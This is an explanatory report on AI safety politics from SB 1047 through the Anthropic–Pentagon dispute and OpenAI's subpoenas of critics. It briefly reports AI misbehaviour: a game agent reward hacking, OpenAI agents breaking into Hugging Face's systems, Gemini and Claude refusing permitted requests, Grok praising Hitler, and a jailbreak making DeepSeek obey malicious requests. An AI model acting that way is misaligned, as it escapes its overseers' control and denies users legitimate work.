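Most of the largest AI developers opposed SB 1047, though they would be expected to support it, or at least stay silent, if it served their interests. Google wrote that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", and Meta wrote that it would deter innovation, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). OpenAI also sent a letter of opposition. In *Lies and deception*, a hostile account of the campaign against the bill, Lovely complained that OpenAI offered few arguments of its own and relied on the opposition of Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress.

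Hinton, Bengio, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building large models, all endorsed the bill. The campaign group Encode Justice co-sponsored it. Sunny Gandhi, the group's vice-president for political affairs, told Fortune (2024) that he had not expected such a massive counter-offensive.

The simplest explanation for the companies' opposition is cost, since the bill put duties, audits and possible penalties on them and almost nothing on their smaller rivals. Defenders of the capture theory can fairly reply that large companies might still want a different law. Altman had supported federal licensing, and a company can sensibly oppose a state bill that would bind it while asking Congress for one it expects to shape. The companies' opposition to SB 1047 therefore doesn't rule out every form of capture. But three of the biggest companies tried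 to stop a serious safety bill, although Andreessen and Ng had predicted that big companies would welcome such rules.

Anthropic's behaviour is harder to classify. In July Anthropic (2024) told legislators that it did not support the bill but would if they made all the changes it proposed, and they made some of them.

| What Anthropic asked for in July | What the final bill did |
|---|---|
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new regulator | Abolished it, but kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models |
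| Limit enforcement before any harm has happened | Limited penalties, but let the attorney general seek court orders |
| Let the quality of a company's safety protocol count when judging whether it took reasonable care | Agreed |
| Remove the perjury clause | Agreed |
| Remove a rule on uniform prices for computing and AI models | Agreed |
| Remove identity checks on large customers of cloud-computing companies | Kept them |
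| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Kept 72 hours |
| Remove contractors from the whistleblower protections | Kept them in |

On 21 August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits of the new version "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. In the same letter, Anthropic (2024) called this version halfway between the original bill and the one the company had proposed.

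The capture theory fits Anthropic in one respect. The company already had a safety policy of the kind the bill required, so complying would have cost it less than it would have cost a competitor starting from nothing. But most of the changes it requested would have eased the requirements on every large developer, including its rivals. Brookings judged that the limit on early enforcement "significantly decreases the protective power" of the bill. Anthropic defended the limit by arguing that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the state might enforce the wrong ones.

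In this case, an AI company did shift a safety rule towards its own preferences. But the change weakened the law, and the safety advocates who wanted a stronger one were among those who lost out.

The companies still disagree about regulation. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Hassabis proposed a standards body funded by industry and overseen by the government, while Amodei called for mandatory safety testing. That month Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed an Nvidia-organised letter in favour of open models. Signing it required little of them, but it is hard to reconcile with Ng's claim that large companies want to regulate open models out of existence. The industry-funded body deserves more suspicion, because companies can influence an examiner they pay.

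### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, Brice (2024) wrote that the veto followed an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry. Pelosi had criticised the bill, and House Science Committee Democrats (2024) had written to the Assembly's speaker that substantial problems remained after the August amendments.

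Newsom's reason for the veto was nearly the opposite of what start-up founders had feared. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in risky settings. He did not accuse anyone of regulatory capture or accept the view that there was no problem to solve, and he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe.

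It is impossible to tell how much the lobbying influenced him. His message opens by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he was evidently thinking about the industry. The false claims about the bill probably affected legislators more than him. Brookings concluded that legislators amended the bill partly to placate people who misunderstood it, for instance by no longer requiring "reasonable assurance" of safety, which opponents had described as requiring proof.

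Wiener introduced SB 53 the next year. The state senate passed it 37–0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Newsom signed it that September.

### Who pays for AI safety

The critics' best argument is about how safety advocates are funded, because it doesn't depend on any company profiting from the advocates' work. People who help to write laws should disclose who pays them, and a single donor with unusual beliefs can distort a debate even if the donor's motives are sincere. Skaggs compared Horizon to a hypothetical foundation, at arm's length from the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC, that paid for foreign policy experts in congressional offices. Most people would want to know about that arrangement, whatever they thought of Israel.

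The sums have grown greatly since 2023, and Coefficient Giving has billion-dollar plans for 2026, but it spends much less on policy groups. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, put that spending at about $15 million in 2024, less than a tenth of what the foundation committed to technical safety, security and training. Individual policy grants can still be large. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, which was almost all of its funding.

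Opponents cite larger figures. *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report by the Bull Moose Project, a hostile campaign group, attributes $3.9 billion in grants to Coefficient Giving and $135 million in political donations, all to Democrats, to its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz. The first figure presumably includes grants for work on malaria, farm animals and everything else the foundation supports. The second, if accurate, gives Republicans an understandable reason for distrust.

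Other donors' spending is harder to add up, but much of the new funding will probably come from people who got rich at AI companies. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public, according to Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). That total covers all causes, and AI safety would get only part of it.

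Such grants already pay for some of the scrutiny of AI companies. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI asked two outside organisations to investigate. One was Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds. Stan points out that as AI fortunes become the main source of such grants, funding for this scrutiny will depend increasingly on AI companies' share prices.

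## How AI safety came to be called "woke AI"

Opponents of SB 1047 argued mainly about costs and competition. From 2025 the Trump administration instead complained that AI safety was a progressive scheme to control what machines may say and do. ("Woke" once meant alert to racial injustice and is now mostly an insult for progressive views on race and gender.) The complaint drew on a real failure at Google. By 2026 officials were calling limits on weapons and surveillance "woke" too.

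### One word for three kinds of work

Companies had practical reasons to use the word "safety" for preventing catastrophe, preventing bias and moderating what chatbots say. Internet firms already had "trust and safety" teams, which dealt with fraud, harassment and illegal posts, and chatbots needed similar rules. The training for these goals also overlaps. Developers commonly ask people to compare a model's answers, then train the model to give answers like the ones those people preferred. The same rater may mark down a bomb recipe, a racial slur and a one-sided answer about abortion. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it covered weapons, cyberattacks, stereotypes and hateful content in one safety document.

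President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also combined AI safety with measures against discrimination. It required developers to report safety tests on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that SB 1047 later used. It told agencies to prevent discrimination by algorithms in housing and public benefits, and to work on labelling AI-generated content. Much of the work went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory that housed the new US AI Safety Institute. Nover wrote for GZERO Media that NIST was to establish safety standards for AI. Conservatives who disliked the provisions on discrimination had grounds for connecting them with the rules on dangerous models, because Biden had signed both in the same order.

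### Google Gemini's image failures

Image generators learn from pictures on the web, so they tend to draw a white man when someone asks for a chief executive. Google tuned its Gemini chatbot to show a wider range of people. In February 2024, users who asked for historical scenes got black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from the Second World War, as well as popes and American Founding Fathers of the wrong race or sex. Gemini also refused some requests for pictures of white people.

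Google stopped Gemini from drawing people on 22 February, three weeks after launching the feature. Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive responsible, wrote in a blog post that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range was plainly wrong, and that the model had become far more cautious than intended and refused harmless requests. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that some of the responses were "completely unacceptable".

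Conservative critics were right about Gemini. Google had built a preference about representation into the product, and it overrode historical fact. But the failure came from an attempt to prevent bias. Google's explanation did not mention tests for dangerous abilities or research on keeping AI under control, and people who feared extinction from AI had no particular interest in the race of the people in Gemini's images.

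### From the Paris speech to a new name

Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a new one against "ideological bias" and "engineered social agendas" in AI. The trade publication Biometric Update called the new order a profound shift in policy.

Vice President JD Vance took this message to an international AI summit in Paris that February, saying that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025). In the same speech, he mocked image generators that had depicted George Washington as black, and asked whether the safety rules that large companies requested would benefit the public or the companies. He thus attacked safety as timidity, political bias and regulatory capture.

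Nobody from the AI Safety Institute attended the summit, and its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced she was leaving the same month, according to NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*. Axios reported that the administration planned to fire NIST's probationary employees. Most of the institute's staff were probationary because the institute was so new.

Britain separated the meanings more carefully. Days after the summit, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would no longer work on bias or disinformation, Fortune (2025) reported. One can disagree with dropping those subjects, but the government at least treated them as separate from preventing catastrophe.

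In March NIST sent a revised agreement to the outside researchers working with the American institute. According to *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a *Wired* report reprinted by EMEA Tribune, the new agreement removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST expected of them and asked them to give priority to reducing ideological bias. It also no longer asked them to develop tools for tracing where content came from and labelling synthetic content.

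The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. But the department told it to keep testing models for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to keep making voluntary testing agreements with companies. The department also told it to examine foreign models and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

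The centre's evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek that September shows how much of the old work survived. When staff used a common trick for getting round a model's restrictions, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The centre, a government office without "safety" in its name, criticised the model for refusing too little.

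The institute's consortium of outside partners returned in 2026, also under a new name. FedScoop reported that it had grown from about 200 members to about 280, though it was unclear what it had been doing since 2024. According to The National (2026), NIST said it would now focus on innovation and adoption, with six groups working on how to measure and evaluate AI. The policy change therefore did most of its visible damage to work on fairness and misinformation. Research on catastrophic risks lost status and some experienced people, but the government kept much of the testing.

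### The order on "woke AI" in federal purchasing

In July 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). Its stated purpose was to stop "ideological biases or social agendas" from distorting what AI models produce. At the signing, Trump said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, Michigan Public reported. The order gives Gemini's images of popes and Founding Fathers as an example of the problem, 17 months after Google apologised for them.

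Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles:

- Truth-seeking: a model should answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- Ideological neutrality: a model should be a non-partisan tool. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

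The order's examples of ideology include diversity, equity and inclusion programmes (DEI), critical race theory and "transgenderism". All are causes of the left, so the order's own neutrality is doubtful. Ryan Hauser of the free-market Mercatus Center told The American Bazaar that ideological neutrality in AI was "really just unworkable" and that companies would change their models' output to suit whoever was in power.

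The order's requirements are lighter than its title suggests. The White House budget office had 120 days to write guidance, and agencies then had 90 days to adopt procedures, according to Mondaq. The guidance came out in December 2025. Agencies must put the principles into their contracts and ask sellers for a usage policy, a description of the model, other basic documents of this kind, and a way for users to report bad answers. A seller can largely comply by disclosing how it has instructed its model. If it breaks the terms and loses the contract, it may have to pay for removing the model. The order also allows exceptions for national security systems, according to ETO AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*.

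None of these principles concerns bioweapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, so the administration's own definition of "woke AI" was about political content. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, soon used the term more broadly. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations" through states such as California, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. SB 53, the California law that Anthropic had backed, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and has no rules about what a chatbot may say on race or gender.

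Sacks would have had a better case against Colorado, whose 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination made developers responsible for guarding against unequal outcomes. A company could plausibly respond by tuning its models as clumsily as Google had. But that law dealt with bias, and Sacks was accusing Anthropic.

Dario Amodei answered with a long public statement listing the Trump policies that Anthropic supported. He also cited studies that found Anthropic's models were not "uniquely politically biased", including one from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. 404 Media thought Amodei was grovelling. His defence was accurate but modest, since a model can be biased without being more biased than its competitors.

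### What Anthropic refused the Pentagon

Anthropic was willing to work with the military. It was the first AI company approved for classified military networks, according to Fortune (2026), and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave it, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The best account of how the relationship broke down is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon already permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

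In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and on letting Claude choose whom to kill. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated, and that Claude was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

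Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, presented the matter as part of the fight against progressive ideology. In a January 2026 speech he promised to end "equitable AI" and DEI, and said the department would not use "AI models that won't allow you to fight wars", according to The Observer's *Guess who the US military just recruited* (2026). He meant Anthropic, according to a person familiar with his thinking cited in Albergotti's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies* (2026). Hegseth also said the department wanted no "chatbots for an Ivy League faculty lounge", according to Nextgov's *The Pentagon's 'woke AI' problem* (2026). Officials were now calling the surveillance and weapons limits themselves "woke". Experts told Michigan Public that the term was ill-defined and seemed to cover any safety protection (*Hegseth threatens to blacklist Anthropic over 'woke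 AI' concerns*, 2026).

On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. Otherwise he would either designate Anthropic a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for emergencies, to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats Claude as dangerous to national security and the other as essential to it.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation in a post that also mocked effective altruism, and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. Over a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm, and Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

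### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two different laws. Judge Lin provisionally blocked the measures on 26 March. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The courts' final rulings contradicted each other on nearly every important point.

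| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Rita Lin | Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, with Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting |
| Law | A procurement law dating from 2010 | A supply chain security law from 2018 |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon thought essential |
| Security risk | No real evidence that Anthropic would sabotage Claude | "Ample support" for the Pentagon's fears |
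| Chance to respond | Inadequate | Adequate |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

Lin relied heavily on the government's own behaviour. Its written justification was a four-page memo, completed after Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment. The memo warned of hidden "backdoors", but the government later retreated from that claim, and Anthropic presented uncontradicted evidence that it could neither see nor alter Claude once the Pentagon was running it. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, the official who had written the memo emailed Amodei to say "we are very close here" on a contract. Agencies were later keen to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model. Lin concluded that officials who truly feared sabotage would not have behaved this way.

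The appeals court deferred much more to the Pentagon. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). He and Rao noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. They also found that Anthropic's support for AI regulation was not why the Pentagon acted (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Henderson disagreed with them about whether the law's definition of a supply chain risk covered the company.

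Anthropic's court victory in August had limited effect. Axios said in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) that the government would probably appeal. A week later, the Pentagon said Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work.

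On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

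The Pentagon has a respectable argument that does not depend on the word "woke". *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. The Pentagon's negotiator recalled Anthropic saying in December that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits, which no general would want to do in the middle of a battle. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* also reports a Pentagon spokesman saying that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human involvement. If so, the two sides disagreed less about what the military should do than about who should make the final decision.

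That would justify the Pentagon buying from another company, which Lin agreed it was free to do. It is a much weaker reason to forbid a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to do its accounts.

Google is the best evidence that the "woke" label had come to depend on whether a company accepted the government's contract terms, rather than on political content. Google's chatbot had drawn the Founding Fathers inaccurately, but the company accepted "lawful" uses, and in early 2026 Hegseth was highlighting it along with xAI. Trump's post comes close to scapegoating in the full sense, since it blamed Anthropic's supposed politics for endangering troops and put useful pressure on the company in a negotiation. The argument that Katsas accepted is different because it rested on something Anthropic had done.

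### Where safety training does affect politics

Conservatives who suspect that chatbots lean left have good evidence. David Rozado, in *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 chatbots, and most scored left of centre. Models that had not been through the later stages of training averaged close to the centre, but their answers were often incoherent, so this is weak evidence about where the lean came from. Shibani Santurkar, Esin Durmus and colleagues compared models with American opinion polls in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) and found that training on human feedback moved models towards the views of liberal, educated and well-off people.

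In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge chatbots' answers to political questions. Respondents thought that nearly all the leading models leaned left, but they saw less slant when the models were asked to be neutral. Companies could therefore reduce the perceived slant without changing their defences against bioweapons.

Safety rules don't fully explain why chatbots lean left. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Suyash Fulay and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. They trained several with the sole aim of scoring true statements above false ones. These models still tended to give left-leaning statements higher scores, and the tendency was stronger in larger models. A company that scrapped every rule about offensive speech might therefore still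 end up with a left-leaning model.

The charge of "woke AI" fits content moderation best. Someone has to decide whether a joke is hateful or a claim about immigration is misinformation, and technology companies' staff are not politically typical. Choosing the opposite politics doesn't remove the problem. In July 2025, xAI told its chatbot Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and Grok soon praised Hitler.

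Most work on catastrophic risk has no political content of this kind. A model could alarm the testers at METR and Apollo Research, or be able to plan a cyberattack, regardless of which party it sounded like. A refusal to explain how to spread anthrax is a safety precaution with nothing progressive about it.

There is still some overlap, because alignment researchers try to give models good values and people disagree about which values are good. Anthropic's limits were also partly moral, since it told the Pentagon that giving them up would contradict its "deeply held values". That can fairly be called an ideology, but American conservatives are at least as likely as progressives to fear a government that watches all its citizens.

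### Conservatives who want AI safety rules

AI safety is not simply a progressive cause, and it has Republican supporters. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri and a frequent critic of "woke" companies, worked with Richard Blumenthal on the 2023 licensing plan. In September 2025 the two proposed a law that would require developers to submit their most advanced models to federal testing before release. Hawley is at least as worried about jobs and children as about extinction, but the testing would cover loss of control.

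The broadest revolt came in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to remove a ban on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill. Many senators wanted to protect children, musicians or their states' right to make laws, and most were not voting for AI safety as such, but they did reject the idea that regulating AI was a left-wing project. Three months later Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence.

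Anthropic also had support from the right in court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists briefs supporting Anthropic from the libertarian Cato Institute, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation and the centre-right Foundation for American Innovation. Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI plan while working at the White House, joined the last of these. Cato has little enthusiasm for AI regulation, so its brief is better evidence of concern about free speech than about dangerous AI.

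## October 2025: the White House accuses Anthropic and OpenAI subpoenas its critics

Anthropic's relations with the Trump administration turned openly hostile in October 2025, four months before the Pentagon's ultimatum. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, started the quarrel by attacking an essay by one of the company's founders. A few days earlier, a lawyer at a tiny non-profit had accused OpenAI of using a lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Investors, academics and journalists had questioned safety advocates' motives for years, but Sacks held government office, and OpenAI was subpoenaing its critics' private messages.

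### Clark's essay and Sacks's reply

On 13 October Jack Clark published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes. Clark said that with AI the light reveals "a real and mysterious creature", and that he was "deeply afraid".

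Clark gave two main reasons. The first was that AI systems can pursue the wrong goal with great persistence. He and Dario Amodei had seen this at OpenAI in 2016, when a program playing a boat-racing game kept setting its boat on fire to collect points instead of finishing the race. The second was that AI systems were starting to write parts of the code for their successors. Clark added that his policy ideas did not depend on whether the systems were conscious.

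Clark's proposals were milder than his imagery. He wanted AI companies to listen more to labour groups and religious leaders, and told the public to "force" companies to publish data on jobs, users' mental health and misaligned systems. But he also said a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things" and that people should have policies ready for one. A suspicious reader could read this as a plan to exploit fear. Clark questioned his opponents' motives too, saying some people were spending huge sums to convince the public that AI was just a tool.

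Sacks replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". His colleague Sriram Krishnan broadened the attack to an "AI safety industrial complex". Krishnan argued that effective altruists and the AI safety lobby had traditionally sided with the left and were angry about losing influence (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

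Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He compared transparency rules to labels on food and medicine, and warned that without such rules the public might eventually demand the sort of restrictive regulation that had held back nuclear power.

A week after Sacks's post, Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, which also defended Claude against the charge of political bias. He argued that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups because tens of thousands of them were its customers. This is only a partial answer, because a company can depend on start-ups that build products with its models while wanting fewer start-ups that train competing models.

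Reid Hoffman, whose firm had invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys". Sacks responded by accusing Hoffman of funding "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump. Sacks denied targeting Anthropic, noting that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use. He said the company had chosen to portray itself as Trump's foe.

That last complaint had some basis. Amodei had once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord", as Nolan notes, and had missed a White House dinner for technology executives in September. Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* also mentions a report that Anthropic had refused to let federal law enforcement use Claude for domestic surveillance. *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) reports that Amodei visited Washington in December to repair the relationship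 and met administration officials and senators from both parties. The Pentagon dispute soon showed that the repair had not lasted.

### The moratorium and SB 53

Sacks was right that Anthropic had helped to preserve state regulation. Amodei called the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws "too blunt", and Anthropic lobbied against it. Anthropic was also the only major AI company to publicly support California's SB 53. OpenAI said it could "live with" the bill, but only after it had passed.

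Sacks's claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" is much harder to defend. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Colorado had passed its law on algorithmic discrimination in 2024, and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had already got SB 1047 through the legislature, at first without Anthropic's support. Sacks had an obvious reason to prefer his explanation, because being outwitted by a company was less embarrassing than having persuaded almost no senators.

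SB 53 is also a poor instrument for capturing a market. As Goldman (2025) explained in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, it requires certain developers of the most advanced models to:

- publish the framework they use to manage risks
- publish a transparency report when they release a model or change one substantially
- report critical safety incidents to the state
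- share their assessments of catastrophic risks with the state

It also protects whistleblowers. Unlike SB 1047, it does not require developers to be able to shut a model down or to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation.

According to Amodei, legislators wrote the law to exempt companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. It would cover most start-ups, so the law could hardly keep them out of the market. Anthropic's sales were then running at about $7 billion a year.

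SB 53 did suit Anthropic. The company already published a safety framework, so the law required little new work from it. The law also gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, the deadline Anthropic had unsuccessfully requested for SB 1047. But Google and OpenAI published frameworks too, so any advantage the rules gave large companies would have helped Anthropic's biggest competitors about as much as Anthropic.

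Sacks's better argument was that fifty sets of state rules could overwhelm a small company even if each set were reasonable. Amodei largely agreed, and said that Anthropic preferred a single federal standard but would not wait for Congress to write one. He objected to the moratorium because it would have blocked state laws without putting anything in their place.

OpenAI's conduct over SB 53 arguably looks more like regulatory capture than Anthropic's does. While legislators were still negotiating the bill, OpenAI urged Governor Gavin Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined an international framework such as the European Union's code of practice. Nathan Calvin, the lawyer who had made accusations against OpenAI before Sacks's post, thought this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from the bill's main requirements.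 OpenAI said that it had never opposed the bill and had only suggested ways to make it consistent with other rules. Even if so, it was asking for an exception that large companies could use more easily than small ones.

### Political money, a "DMV for AI" and a leaked bill

Anthropic gave its critics more to examine in February 2026, when it donated $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates of both parties who favour AI regulation. The sum was large for a five-year-old company, but much smaller than the more than $100 million that the industry's main super PAC had already raised to oppose such candidates. The donation does not settle why Anthropic wants regulation, since a company would have reason to support these candidates whether it sincerely feared AI or hoped to write the rules. It does mean that voters should treat Anthropic as a political spender with commercial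 interests, like its opponents.

Sacks repeated his accusation in August 2026, after leaving the government. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) describes the accusation coming up on the podcast Sacks co-hosts. The investor Gavin Baker said that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's spokeswoman called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks pointed out that Amodei himself had not directly denied it. That is true, but it is weak evidence that the second-hand quotation is accurate.

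Amodei had answered the podcast in a long post on X, saying that Anthropic tried to propose rules that slowed the leading companies and gave smaller ones an advantage. Sacks responded that an AI regulator would resemble the DMV, the state driving-licence offices notorious for their queues, and that models would wait for approval while China's developers carried on. Kahn took Amodei's side, citing Stuart Russell, who often says that a sandwich shop in San Francisco faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. Yet the city has more than 3,000 restaurants. Kahn conceded that large chains find it easier to comply, so the example suggests that regulatory capture is avoidable but doesn't rule it out.

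The two men also disagreed about the concentration of AI. Amodei wrote in his post that the cost of computing power concentrates AI even when anyone can download a model, and that he wanted rules that left room for such models. Sacks replied that Amodei thought advanced AI was too powerful to distribute, whereas he himself thought it was too powerful to concentrate in a few hands. Someone could agree with Sacks on this without believing that Anthropic was lying about the danger.

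Baker came closer to scapegoating when he separately blamed Amodei's warnings for the public's dislike of AI and for local opposition to data centres. Amodei thought the cause was a lack of trust, and said the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised. People who live near data centres can also object to noise and electricity bills, whether or not they have heard Amodei's warnings.

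On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal law that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. The draft is a better guide to what the company wanted than either man's posts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, the organisations evaluating models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that part was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

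Sacks had accused Anthropic of frightening the government into adopting strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. The leaked bill suggests that the company wanted fairly lenient rules. This weakens his version of the charge but does not clear Anthropic, because a weak federal law that displaces stronger state laws would benefit every large developer. Anthropic might reply that a stricter bill had no chance in Congress. Even so, safety advocates were right to criticise the company for writing a law to govern itself and showing it to legislators before showing it to the public.

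### OpenAI's subpoenas

Calvin was the general counsel of Encode, formerly called Encode Justice, which had co-sponsored SB 1047 and worked on SB 53. In August 2025, as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner, a sheriff's deputy came to his home and handed him a subpoena from OpenAI demanding documents. OpenAI had also subpoenaed Encode. Calvin waited until Newsom had signed SB 53 to describe the visit publicly, on 10 October, because he did not want a fight with OpenAI to distract from the bill.

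The demands came out of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company. At least four other groups received them:

- The Midas Project, a watchdog group whose founder, Tyler Johnston, also got a personal subpoena at his home in Oklahoma
- LASST, a legal advocacy group
- Ekō, which organises campaigns against large corporations
- CANI, a coalition opposed to OpenAI's restructuring

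Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, published the list of documents that OpenAI had demanded from Calvin, expecting it to show that the company was interested in Musk. The blogger thezvi transcribed all nine requests in *OpenAI #15*, a post very hostile to the company. Six concerned Musk, people or organisations that OpenAI linked to him, or bids to buy OpenAI. In the other three, OpenAI demanded the name of every Encode donor with the dates and amounts, every document about OpenAI's governance, and every document about SB 53 or its potential effect on OpenAI.

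Kwon called subpoenas a normal part of litigation and said that lawyers routinely ask for "all" documents and then negotiate a narrower request. He also said the process server had phoned Calvin beforehand. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and Kwon thought it odd for a safety group to side with Musk when it had not fully disclosed its funding. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, wanted to know whether the groups' backers owned shares in competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

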